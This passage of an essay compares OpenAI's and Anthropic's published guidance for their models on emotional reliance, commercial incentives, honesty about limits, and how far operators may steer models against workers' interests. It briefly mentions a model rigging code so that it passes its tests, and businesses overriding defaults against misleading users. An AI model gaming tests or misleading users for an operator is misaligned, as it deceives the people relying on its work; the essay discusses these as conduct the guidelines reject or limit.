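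Anthropic leaves more to the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes acceptable forms of reliance as those "that a person would endorse on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or moralizing. A man who had thought carefully about his solitude and was happy with it could pass Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's rule would still forbid a model to weaken his desire for company.

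Both companies also address the commercial motive. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI intends to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In one of its examples, a user who is short of money is curious about the paid version of ChatGPT, and the model replies that the free version may be enough for his needs. This way of lessening a want is easy to approve of, even though he didn't ask for it, because both options stay open, he can see the reasons, and the company loses a sale. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good.

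Both clearly support the woman with the letters. OpenAI tells its models to be explicit when they can't carry out an instruction, and its *Model Release Notes* record that it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. In a programming example, Askell and colleagues say that if Claude can't find a proper way to make code pass its tests, it should tell the user and not rig the code to pass.

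These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully behave as it intends. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, which should make it easier to see how well the models follow the rule about companionship.

The worker has the least protection. OpenAI forbids its models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda, but here the agenda is her employer's. Businesses that build on its models can have them argue for a point of view and explicitly override the default against misleading users, although OpenAI warns that deceiving people may break its usage policies. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to treat a business much as an employee treats a manager, and to follow unexplained instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate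 reason for them. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the business, and there are some user protections that no business can override.

On that approach, Claude could probably accept an instruction not to discuss pay disputes, since an employer might reasonably want specialists to handle them. Claude should refuse to persuade staff that they have no claim when they do. An instruction to be sympathetic and keep morale up falls in between, and is the one an ordinary employer is most likely to write.
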